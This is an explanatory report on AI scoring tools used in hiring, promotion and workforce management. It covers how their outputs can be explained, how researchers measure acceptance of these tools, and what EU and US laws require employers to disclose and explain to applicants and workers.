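# Explaining AI-based personnel decisions, and whether explanations change acceptance of the tools

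## AI tools in personnel decisions and the ways to explain them

Employers use software to screen job applicants, rate staff, assign work and advise on promotion and dismissal. Some of these programs apply rules written by people, but many now use machine learning to derive scoring rules from past data. A personnel tool is software of either kind that scores, ranks, recommends or decides about applicants or workers. The decision subject is the applicant or worker it scores. The decision-maker is the recruiter, HR employee or manager who receives the score and acts on it.

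An explanation describes why a tool produced a particular output or how it works in general. Lawmakers increasingly require employers to provide one, partly in the hope that applicants, staff and managers will accept the tools more readily and use them better. Researchers have tested in many ways whether explanations have these effects, but the results are hard to compare unless the terms are defined carefully, because "explanation" and "acceptance" can each mean several different things.

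### The tools

*Recruitment rewired*, a report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes recruitment tools in detail. More than 30 employers spoke to the ICO voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026, so the findings may make employers in general look better than they are. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, these employers mostly used the tools at the start of the hiring process, before any direct human contact. They used them for jobs that draw many applicants and for graduate roles, where CVs give little information. Some tools score and rank CVs and written applications. Others score games, psychometric tests or answers to interview questions.

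Several models can contribute to a single interview score. The software vendor Hirevue (2025) reports that, in its own product, a transcription program turns the candidate's recorded answer into text, and a language model turns the text into a mathematical representation of its meaning. Another model, which Hirevue trained on expert evaluators' ratings, then predicts the rating an expert would give. Recruiters see the candidates ranked and grouped into tiers. Because the score predicts an expert's rating of the interview, it does not directly measure how well the candidate would do the job.

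Employers also use tools to predict turnover and manage people they already employ. Turnover prediction estimates how likely each employee is to leave. The model in *Employee Turnover Prediction* (2025) combines facts about the employee and the company with the influence of competitors to show HR managers who may need persuading to stay. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* lists 15 such uses, from drawing up schedules and assigning clients to tracking work speed, setting targets and sanctioning poor performance. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firms had at least one of these tools, compared with 40% in Japan and an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain. These figures include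 software that doesn't use AI. For tools that evaluate workers, the European figure is only 35%.

### From a score to a decision

A score affects an applicant only when someone attaches a consequence to it. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) describes the sequence. The applicant submits a CV or answers a chatbot's questions, and the employer's system looks for certain words, skills or qualifications, then scores, ranks or filters the application. High scorers may go on to an interview with the hiring manager. The system may reject an application below a set threshold before any recruiter has read it.

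People shape the result at several points. Recruiters set the weights for qualities such as adaptability, and someone chooses the pass mark. Hiring managers also choose how much attention to give each candidate, and their practice can differ greatly from policy. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager sees every candidate's answers along with a red, amber or green score. She has been trained to review them all, but she starts with the greens, looks at some ambers and barely glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as automated decisions, even though the manager made them herself.

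An invented example will make the arithmetic plain. A company scores its staff for promotion with this formula:

promotion score = 0.5 × sales rating + 0.3 × peer rating + 0.2 × years of service

The company promotes anyone who scores at least 3.6. One employee has a sales rating of 4, a peer rating of 3 and two years of service. Her score is 2.0 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 3.3, so the company turns her down. The average employee, with ratings of 3.5 and 3.5 and three years of service, scores 3.4 and would also miss the cutoff. The decision depends on the cutoff as well as the formula, since the first employee would have been promoted if the company had set the cutoff at 3.3.

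### Disclosure, interpretable models and explanations added afterwards

Disclosure means telling people that a tool is being used, what it is for and what data it uses. The company could inform its staff that it scores promotion candidates on sales, peer ratings and length of service. That would be useful, but the rejected employee still could not work out why she was turned down. *Designing Fair AI for Managing Employees in Organizations* (2020) similarly distinguishes showing employees the data, the model and the purpose from describing decisions to them in human terms.

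Most of the privacy notices that the ICO reviewed were too general to inform candidates properly, and some employers merely pointed to another company's policy. In a lawsuit filed in January 2026, two job applicants allege that the hiring platform Eightfold AI secretly gave applicants "likelihood of success" scores from 0 to 5 (National Law Review, *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, 2026). They also allege that the company compiled data from social media profiles and other online sources (Bloomberg Government, *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants*, 2026).

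An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly. The promotion formula is interpretable because anyone who has it can recompute every score by hand. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues for using interpretable models wherever the stakes are high. She defines a black box as a model that is either too complicated for anyone to comprehend or proprietary. By that definition, the promotion formula would also be a black box if the company kept it secret.

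The alternative is to keep the black box and explain its output afterwards, usually with a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin objects that the copy can never match fully, because a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. The copy may also reach the same answers through a different calculation. Suppose that older staff at the company tend to have served longer. A second model might then reproduce most promotion decisions with the rule "employees under 30 do not get promoted". That rule would describe the outcomes fairly well but misdescribe the original calculation, which doesn't use age. An explanation is called faithful if it matches what actually produced the output.

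Rudin also disputes that simple models must be less accurate. She finds that they often do about as well as complex ones when the data are structured and the variables are meaningful. This argument is strong for sales figures, ratings and years of service, but weaker for CVs and interview transcripts, which are free text with no obvious short list of variables to put in a formula.

### The promotion score explained in three ways

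A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all cases. For the promotion score, it gives the cutoff and the weights, which are 50% for sales, 30% for peer ratings and 20% for service. The employee can see what the company rewards and check the arithmetic, but she cannot see which of her own results held her back or how she compares with anyone else.

A local explanation accounts for one output. One common form is feature importance, which shows how much each input raised or lowered the score compared with a reference point, such as the average employee. Each input's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the employee's value for that input and the average.

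| Input | Her value | Average | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales rating | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Peer rating | 3 | 3.5 | 0.3 | −0.15 |
| Years of service | 2 | 3 | 0.2 | −0.20 |
| Total | | | | −0.10 |

The contributions add up to the difference between her 3.3 and the average of 3.4. SHAP, one of the most popular explanation methods for machine learning, would give exactly the same contributions for this formula. It splits a prediction into the average prediction plus one contribution per input. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) explains why SHAP works so well here. In an additive model, where each input contributes separately, the SHAP value of an input depends on that input alone.

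*Mitigating Attrition* (2025), which describes a model for predicting staff departures, points out that plain importance scores rank the factors without showing how they influence the prediction. The signed values in this table show the employee that her sales helped and that her short service hurt most. But they account only for her shortfall of 0.10 against the average, while she missed the promotion by 0.30. The choice of comparison can also reverse a sign. If the company compared her with recently promoted colleagues whose sales ratings averaged 4.2, her sales would count as −0.10, although nothing about her or the formula would have changed.

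A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the output to differ. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* to give people useful information without describing a model's inner workings. They wanted the person judged to understand the decision, have grounds for contesting it, and know what to change next time. The employee needs 0.3 more points, which could come from a peer rating of 4, another 1.5 years of service, a sales rating of 4.6, or a mixture such as one more year and a peer rating of about 3.3. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals because the smallest change is not always one that the person can make.

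The advice has limits. Another 1.5 years would bring her to exactly 3.6, so a drop of 0.1 in her sales rating over that time would leave her below the cutoff. The company might also raise the cutoff or change the weights. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) illustrates the general point with a simplified hiring system in which applicants learn the recruiter's preference only after applying. A rejected applicant then knows exactly why they got no offer but is no better able to secure one in the next round.

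Explanations of complex models can also mislead. People who receive a counterfactual tend to assume that going beyond the suggested change won't make the result worse, and that small changes to other inputs won't matter. Günther and colleagues show that both assumptions can fail with a random forest, a common type of model that combines many decision trees. SHAP values invite similar mistakes. In one of their medical examples, the SHAP values for age rose with age across similar patients, but raising only the age of one of those patients lowered the predicted risk. With the promotion formula, more service always means a higher score, but a person facing an unknown model cannot assume that its inputs work this way.

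None of the three explanations shows whether the weights are justified. The employee may reasonably ask why service should count for a fifth of the score, whether her sales rating reflects a poor territory, or whether her colleagues rate women and men alike. Wachter and colleagues state that a counterfactual describes only what the output depends on, which need not reflect reality. To defend the weights, the company would need other evidence, such as how well people with high scores performed after promotion. The explanations do help her find an error in the inputs. If her peer rating was really 4 and someone typed 3, she now knows that she would have got the job without the mistake.

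### Language models and written reasons

Suppose the company replaces the formula with a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue a passage word by word. The company gives the model the employee's file and asks for a promotion rating from 1 to 5. The company no longer has three weights to publish. The rating depends on billions of numerical settings, none of which stands for "peer rating", and a sentence in one appraisal can change the effect of a sentence in another. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues already thought it extremely challenging to convey the internal state of a model with millions of variables to a layperson. The company could still delete a passage from the file and see whether the rating changes, but the result would apply to that file and that wording of the request, and might not hold for the next employee.

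LLMs can, however, write fluent reasons, and vendors have begun to offer these instead. Hirevue uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to identify predefined behaviours in candidates' answers and to write detailed explanations of their competency ratings. A separate Hirevue model produces the scores, so the explanations come from a different system than the scores do. Even if a single LLM did both jobs, its explanations would still be newly generated text rather than a record of how it calculated the scores.

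For the employee, such a text might read, "Strong sales results, but she needs to build wider support among colleagues." This is easier to read than a table of contributions and sounds like advice. But it gives no cutoff or quantities, so she cannot tell whether her colleagues' comments lowered the rating at all, or how much better they would have to be.

### Who needs which explanation

Researchers on explainable AI (XAI) commonly sort the audiences for explanations by role. One scheme, which *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) takes up, distinguishes developers, users, deployers and affected parties. For personnel decisions, the audiences also include the bodies that represent workers and the authorities that supervise employers.

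The decision subject mainly needs a local explanation: what data the company held about her, what counted against her, and what she could contest or change. The decision-maker needs to notice when the score is wrong for the person at hand. A manager who can see the promotion formula knows that it omits, say, the employee's success in running a difficult project, and can consider that separately. Rudin makes the same argument about judges, some of whom may not realise that a risk score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. In the OECD survey, 27% of the managers who use algorithmic management said they could not follow the logic of the tools' decisions or recommendations.

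A works council, the elected body that represents employees in countries such as Germany and Austria, deals more with the general rule behind a tool's decisions than with single cases. Covington's *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026) notes that German councils can have rights to information, consultation or full co-determination over an AI tool, depending on what it does. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) concludes from the EU's then-draft directive on platform work that giving reasons for individual decisions calls for local explanations, while consulting workers' representatives calls for global ones.

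*Stakeholder-specific adoption of AI in HRM* (2025) reports three workshops with a group of 12 active and prospective workers' representatives. The researchers offered them three levels of transparency, and nobody thought that information about the data sources alone was enough. The group settled on disclosure of the decision variables, meaning the reasons for a system's decision, although it also discussed counterfactuals as a suitable option. One participant explained that a representative cannot challenge a decision without knowing how it came about. The group was small and a trade union federation helped to select it, so the study shows what informed representatives may ask for, but not how common the view is.

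Regulators need material they can check. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) names well-documented evidence and audit trails. For the promotion score, that would mean a record of who chose the weights and why, the scores of all candidates, and every case in which a manager overruled the result. This record would be of little use to the rejected employee. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that the formality auditors want can conflict with the simplicity end users want and with managers' wish to build trust.

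### What counts as acceptance

Acceptance is the willingness to use a tool or abide by its decisions. Researchers measure it in at least six ways, and the measure they choose often depends on whom they study.

- **Stated trust** is how far people say they would depend on the tool.
- **Perceived fairness** is how fair they judge an outcome, the procedure behind it or the information they received about it.
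- **Intention to use** is what decision-makers, or applicants choosing where to apply, say they would do in future.
- **Reliance** is how far a decision-maker actually follows the tool's output.
- **Compliance** is whether a worker carries out an instruction or abides by a decision, for example by working the shift that the software assigned.
- **Quitting** covers workers who leave, and its nearest equivalent in recruitment is the applicant who withdraws.

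Whether employees think a promotion score is fair can easily differ from how they act on it. Behaviour is harder to fake than an answer on a questionnaire, but more things influence it. An employee who is denied promotion may find the score unfair and still comply with it, because she cannot appeal and needs the salary. She may also leave for a company that will promote her now, even if she thinks the score is perfectly fair.

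Stated attitudes toward a tool also differ from understanding of it. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, showed 410 HR managers in Germany a dashboard that ranks job applicants, first without an explanation and then with one. For 136 of them, the explanation was an overview of the model's ranking criteria, which is a global explanation. Their average rating of the dashboard, on a scale that combined trust, clarity and usefulness, rose from 2.85 to 3.11, but they answered fewer factual questions about it correctly. Among managers who rated their knowledge of AI as low, the average number of correct answers fell from 2.73 to 2.17 out of five, and it fell in the medium and high groups too. Because the explanation always came in the second round, tiredness may account for part of the drop, but it would not explain the higher ratings.

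Reliance needs particular care, because a higher figure can be a bad sign. Overreliance is following a tool when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Take 100 yes-or-no promotion cases in which the tool recommends correctly 80 times. A manager who rejects a wrong recommendation makes the right decision, so the results might look like this:

| | Follows correct advice (of 80) | Follows wrong advice (of 20) | Total followed | Right decisions |
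|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Explanation that persuades | 64 | 20 | 84 | 64 |
| Explanation that helps to spot errors | 68 | 2 | 70 | 86 |

These invented numbers show how a study that measured only how often managers followed the tool would misjudge which explanation works best. It would find a gain of 14 points from the persuasive explanation and no effect from the one that improved decisions most. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) lists helping people to recognise mistaken recommendations as one purpose of explanations. It also helps if decision-makers know how good their own judgment is. In an experiment on turnover prediction with 108 HR staff, *The Explanation Matters* (Baum, Weber and Kolb, 2023) found that transparent models let participants assess their own performance more accurately.

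Overreliance can look like ordinary time-saving. The ICO frequently saw evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. An explanation attached to a low score doesn't help the candidate if nobody opens the file.

A team's acceptance of a tool also differs from the average of its members' ratings, because a tool that needs everyone's cooperation can fail even when its average rating is respectable. For example, two teams of ten might rate the promotion score from 1 to 5. In one, everybody gives it a 3. In the other, five people give it a 5 and five give it a 1. Both teams average 3, but the formula depends on peer ratings. If the five opponents in the second team refuse to submit any, their supportive colleagues' scores rest on about half as many opinions.

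Team members also influence one another. A survey records what each person thinks alone, but a team that discusses the tool may turn against it after hearing one convincing story of an unjust rejection. *Stakeholder-specific adoption of AI in HRM* used group workshops instead of separate interviews to observe how a collective opinion forms. Sometimes a formal body decides for everyone. "Without a work council agreement there is no AI", one of the representatives said. In every country in the OECD survey except the United States, staff resistance was the second most common reason, after cost, that managers gave for not adopting algorithmic management.

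## What the law requires employers to disclose and explain

The European Union and several American states and cities require employers that score people with software to tell them so. Fewer laws require employers to explain why a person got a particular result.

Much of this law is new or still changing. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and New York City has enforced its law on hiring tools since 2023. Colorado's act and California's regulations on automated decisions both take effect on 1 January 2027. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. The directive covers couriers, drivers and others who get their work through an app. The EU's AI Act classes most recruitment and personnel software as high-risk, but the EU has postponed the main duties for such software until 2 December 2027.

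### Who must be told

Under most of these laws, what employers must disclose and explain depends on how much the tool contributed to the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the example of online recruiting without any human intervention. An applicant whom the software rejects for falling below a threshold therefore has a strong claim under Article 22, but one whose file a recruiter has read and weighed does not. An employer may therefore be tempted to add a nominal human step to avoid the rule.

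In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid explaining an automated score by leaving the final decision to someone else. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a German credit agency, SCHUFA, gave a loan applicant a poor score, and a bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would be left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

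The ruling concerns credit, but recruiters and software vendors often divide the work in the same way. Much would depend on how closely the employer follows the scores. If recruiters rejected 398 of the 400 applicants whom a tool had graded red, the employer would struggle to show that the recruiters had decided those cases themselves.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act but leaves Article 22 of the GDPR unchanged. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a separate bill that would let companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with provisions that depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, which is why the ICO examined how hiring managers treat low scores.

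The AI Act also covers tools that only assist a human decision. Point 4 of its Annex III lists high-risk systems for targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. It also lists systems for making decisions about promotion, dismissal and terms of work, allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring performance. Article 26 requires employers to tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using one at work. A vendor can sometimes avoid the high-risk label by showing that its tool performs only a minor or preparatory task, but not if the tool profiles people, as most scoring tools do.

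The AI Act applies only to AI, and its preamble excludes systems that merely execute rules written by people, so it probably would not cover the promotion formula with three weights chosen by managers. Colorado's SB 26-189 is not limited to AI. According to Littler, an employment law firm, it covers any technology that processes personal data and computes an output, including kinds that employers used long before AI became common. A spreadsheet with the promotion formula could therefore qualify.

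Colorado's act protects "consumers", which the law firm Ogletree Deakins notes expressly includes employees and applicants who live in the state. According to Littler, the act excludes independent contractors and people who live elsewhere. The Platform Work Directive does cover self-employed people, and it requires platforms to inform workers' representatives too.

The Colorado duties apply when a tool "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The state attorney general adopted rules for judging this on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026) quotes the central provision in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters. The state presumes material influence if a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer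 reviews that output before or during the decision.

The employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the score, and had enough time, expertise and authority to do so. Evidence that the employer made a decision that went against the tool's output also helps.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption still applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager simply hires the candidate with the highest score.

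California's privacy regulations would treat that careful manager differently because they apply only to tools that "substantially replace" human decision-making, as Zweifel-Keegan explains. A tool falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret its output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The regulations also exempt many smaller employers, since they cover only companies that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, process the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or make most of their revenue by selling or sharing personal data. Colorado has no exemption for small employers, and its law covers nonprofits.

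New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring and promotion tools only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can therefore stay outside the law by giving the interview slightly more weight than the score. Illinois's HB 3773 requires notice whenever an employer uses AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and discharge, regardless of how much weight the employer gives its output.

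### When they must be told

Most of the laws require employers to give notice before they use the tool. The GDPR requires them to tell applicants about solely automated decisions when collecting their data. California requires notice at or before collection, and New York City requires it at least ten business days before the employer uses the tool. Under the Platform Work Directive, platforms must inform applicants before the selection procedure starts and workers by their first working day.

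Colorado also requires employers to give notice before using these tools, but the requirement is easy to meet. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that a prominent public notice is enough if people can easily reach it where they deal with the employer, for instance through a link near the application form. Applicants may well skip it, as they do other privacy notices.

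Rules that apply after a decision matter more to a person who has just lost a job or failed to get one. In Colorado, the employer must write to the person within 30 days of an adverse outcome, even if the person doesn't ask. Under the Platform Work Directive, a platform that suspends or closes a worker's account must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Under the GDPR, people can request information about a decision, and the employer normally has one month to answer. The GDPR provides for a fuller explanation, but an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her has little reason to ask for it.

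According to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026), Connecticut employers have had to disclose since 1 October 2026 whether AI was involved in a mass layoff. They must do so in the advance notice that federal law requires for such layoffs. The disclosure covers the layoff as a whole and does not tell individual workers why they were chosen.

### What the explanation must contain

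Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions, and about the significance and likely consequences of those decisions for them. Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or reasons for the individual result. The Court of Justice settled much of this in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22).

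A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, and neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet that standard. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have changed the result, which is effectively a counterfactual explanation.

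For the employee with a promotion score of 3.3, this would mean an explanation such as "You needed 3.6. A peer rating of 4 instead of 3 would have been enough." Giving her the company's source code would not meet the requirement. The words "actually applied" also make the explanation's faithfulness a legal matter. If a language model writes a plausible reason that played no part in the score, the employer has arguably not explained the procedure it used, even if the text is clear.

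Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, as Dun & Bradstreet did. The court did not accept that as a blanket reason for refusal. The company has to submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see.

Article 86 of the AI Act provides a separate right when a human makes a decision based on a high-risk AI tool's output. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. According to Agent Liability EU's guide for companies, *EU AI Act Article 86*, the duty to explain falls on the organisation using the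 system, not the vendor.

The wording covers both the software and the human decision, which is sensible because the score may explain only part of the result. But "main elements" is vague. The article does not require numerical weights, and the Court of Justice has not yet established how much detail is enough.

The Platform Work Directive is more specific, requiring platforms to disclose the main parameters of their automated decision systems and the relative importance of each, which amounts to a global explanation. Workers can also obtain an explanation of any individual decision a system made or supported. For the most serious decisions, such as closing an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons without being asked.

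According to the law firm ZwillGen, Colorado's act requires employers to send a letter after an adverse outcome with a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it, an account of the person's rights, and a simple way to request more information. That further information covers the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of the personal data used. An employer could apparently satisfy the description requirement by writing, "We did not select you for an interview. Our software scored your application, and a recruiter used the score to choose candidates." The applicant would learn that the score mattered, but not why it was low.

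Colorado's 2024 AI act, which never took effect, would have required more of employers, including a statement of the principal reasons for an adverse decision. Ogletree Deakins notes that the new act also drops the earlier duties to assess a system's impact, run a risk management programme and take reasonable care against discrimination.

California's regulations come closer to requiring companies to give reasons, but they cover few tools. On request, the company must disclose the tool's purpose, how the tool processed the person's data (including the parameters and the output), and how the company used that output.

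Illinois and Connecticut require employers only to give notice that they use AI in personnel decisions. New York City's Local Law 144 also requires an independent bias audit and a published summary of the results. The summary may show that a tool selects women less often than men, but it doesn't explain any individual's score. Researchers have found low compliance even with these limited duties.

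| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Notice that a tool is in use | Reasons for the individual decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | In force | Yes, for solely automated decisions | Yes, on request, for the same decisions |
| AI Act, Article 26 | From 2 December 2027 | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Formally applicable since 2 August 2026, with unclear reach | No | Yes, on request |
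| Platform Work Directive | Due in national law by 2 December 2026 | Yes | Yes, and unasked for the most serious decisions |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | From 1 January 2027, enforcement on hold | Yes | Only the decision and the tool's role |
| California privacy regulations | From 1 January 2027 | Yes, if the tool substantially replaces human judgment | Largely, on request |
| Illinois HB 3773 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Yes | No |
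| Connecticut layoff disclosure | In force since 1 October 2026 | Yes, for the layoff as a whole | No |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Yes | No |

In the United States, applicants suing Eightfold AI argue that its scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. If the courts agree, an employer would have to give an applicant a copy of the report before rejecting her because of it, and she could dispute errors.

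### What recruiters and managers must know

The explanations above are for the people being assessed, whereas Article 13 of the AI Act is meant to help the employers who use a tool's output. It requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that employers can interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. If a vendor said nothing about why scores vary, the employer would have little to pass on under Article 86.

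Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and decide to disregard or reverse it. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules don't guarantee that a busy manager will question a poor score, but regulators can check compliance.

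In Colorado, vendors must give employers instructions for human review and documentation of a tool's intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations. Vendors and employers must also keep records for at least three years to show their compliance, according to the official summary of the act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

The EU softened a more general training duty. Employers that use AI must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee a particular level of it.

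### What the person can do next

Under the GDPR, a person subject to a permitted automated decision can demand human intervention, express her point of view and contest the result. She can also have inaccurate data corrected, complain to the data protection authority, or sue. Drivers for Uber and Ola have used these provisions in the Dutch courts.

Under the Platform Work Directive, a worker can ask a platform to review a decision, and the platform must answer with precise, substantiated reasons within two weeks. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. These rights depend on national legislation. In a country that missed the December deadline for passing it, a worker generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company.

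In Colorado, an applicant can request her data, correct factual errors and ask for human review. Zweifel-Keegan notes that she cannot correct opinions, predictions or scores. The distinction is reasonable in principle, since a score is a judgment and not a fact about her. But correcting an error may not help her much unless the employer then recalculates the score or disregards it.

California requires employers to offer either a way to opt out of the automated process or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. A large exception for recruitment covers employers that use the tool solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, provided it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A California bill, SB 947, focuses on current workers. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2026, after the governor vetoed a similar bill the year before. As introduced, it would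 stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone.

In Illinois, HB 3773 makes it a civil rights violation for employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, or to use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Employers don't have to give reasons for their decisions, so an applicant may find it hard to tell whether she has a discrimination claim under the law.

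### The delay to the AI Act

The regulation that postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI is dated 8 July 2026 in the published legal text and entered into force on 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, instead gives 29 May as the adoption date. The rules were postponed mostly because European standards bodies twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards that vendors need. By October 2026, they had published only one, on quality management.

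The amendment postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III. These contain the rules on which systems count as high-risk, the design requirements in Articles 13 and 14, and the employer duties in Article 26. The right to an explanation, in Article 86, belongs to a different chapter, and the amendment left it unchanged. The law firm Steptoe confirms that duties the amendment does not specifically address keep their original dates. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026.

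It is unclear whether anyone can use the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act yet. The article covers decisions based on "high-risk" systems, but the provision that makes recruitment software high-risk does not apply until December 2027. An employer could argue that no recruitment tool is legally high-risk until then. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists recruitment tools and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to. The courts have not settled the question.

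Under the amended Article 111, the act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design later changes significantly. This exemption extends to new copies of the same model. Read literally, it covers the whole regulation, including Article 86, so an applicant's right to an explanation could depend on when the vendor sold the first copy of a program and how much its design has changed since. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply.

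The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. Someone who wants stronger rights could be equally dissatisfied, since applicants must wait about another year for clear notice duties.

### One rejected applicant in Colorado and in the EU

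Suppose a woman in Denver applies for a job as a warehouse supervisor. She has five years of relevant experience, but the company's software misses three of them because of her CV's layout and scores her 58 out of 100. The company usually interviews people who score at least 70. A recruiter looks briefly at the CV and the score and rejects her on 15 March 2027.

The company should already have told her about the tool on its careers page. Because the recruiter saw the score, the state presumes that it influenced the decision, and a brief look at the CV is unlikely to rebut that. The company must therefore write to her by 14 April to describe the decision and the tool's role. On 20 April she asks for more information and a human review. Under the rules Staney describes, the company then has 10 days to confirm the request for review (30 April), 15 days to provide the information (5 May) and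 45 days to complete the review (4 June). The reviewer may not use AI.

If she asks for her personal data, she may discover that three years are missing and have the record corrected. She cannot demand a different score, but the reviewer can consider her real experience. By 4 June, 81 days after the rejection, the company may well have hired someone else.

If the company ignores her, she cannot sue under the act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 he must first give the company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. She could still sue under existing discrimination law if she had evidence of discrimination.

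Suppose she had applied to the same company in Munich. If the software had rejected her without any human involvement, she could ask how it had used her data and what would have changed the result. The company might have to tell her that five years of experience would have raised her score from 58 to 74, which would reveal the error. She could also contest the rejection and have a person consider her objection. The company would need a legal basis for automating the decision.

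The Munich applicant's case is harder because the recruiter looked briefly at her CV. She would have to argue, citing SCHUFA, that the recruiter relied so heavily on the score that the software in effect made the decision. Even if that argument failed, she could still obtain a copy of her personal data and correct it. Article 86 would add a right to an explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the recruiter's decision, but in March 2027 the company could dispute that the article applied to its software.

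In Colorado she would thus be more certain to hear from the company, but in Munich she would be more likely to learn the actual reason if she knew to ask and could show that the decision was automated.

### The dispute over Colorado's rules

Business groups strongly opposed Colorado's presumption while the attorney general was drafting it. The technology industry association CCIA (2026) objected to the act's threshold itself, which it considers far lower than California's. It warned that the broad wording could disrupt ordinary employment practices and leave companies with conflicting duties in different states.

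The attorney general's August draft offered two standards for rebutting the presumption, and the law blog Byte Back (2026) judged that employers would find the second easier to meet. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, that draft also applied the presumption only if the tool's output was consistent with the final decision. In the adopted text that Staney quotes, a decision that contradicts the output is instead one kind of evidence an employer can offer in its defence, which leaves the employer to document its disagreement with the tool.

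The US Chamber of Commerce wanted the presumption narrowed to match the statute. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) also objected on the Chamber's behalf that the final rules were due only shortly before the act took effect, and that the state had published no figures on compliance costs. The attorney general had promised to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw pointed out that the promise was not binding and that nobody had defined the phrase. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after publication, a grace period, or staged deadlines that would begin with human review.

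The complaint about time is hard to dismiss, since the attorney general adopted the rules only six weeks before the act's effective date. The objection to the presumption is weaker, because the employer can record what a recruiter read and how long she spent on it, while an applicant cannot know either. The presumption also decides only whether the act applies, not whether the employer discriminated or made a bad decision. Still, a company whose managers already review every candidate carefully will have to keep evidence of those reviews or treat the tool as covered.

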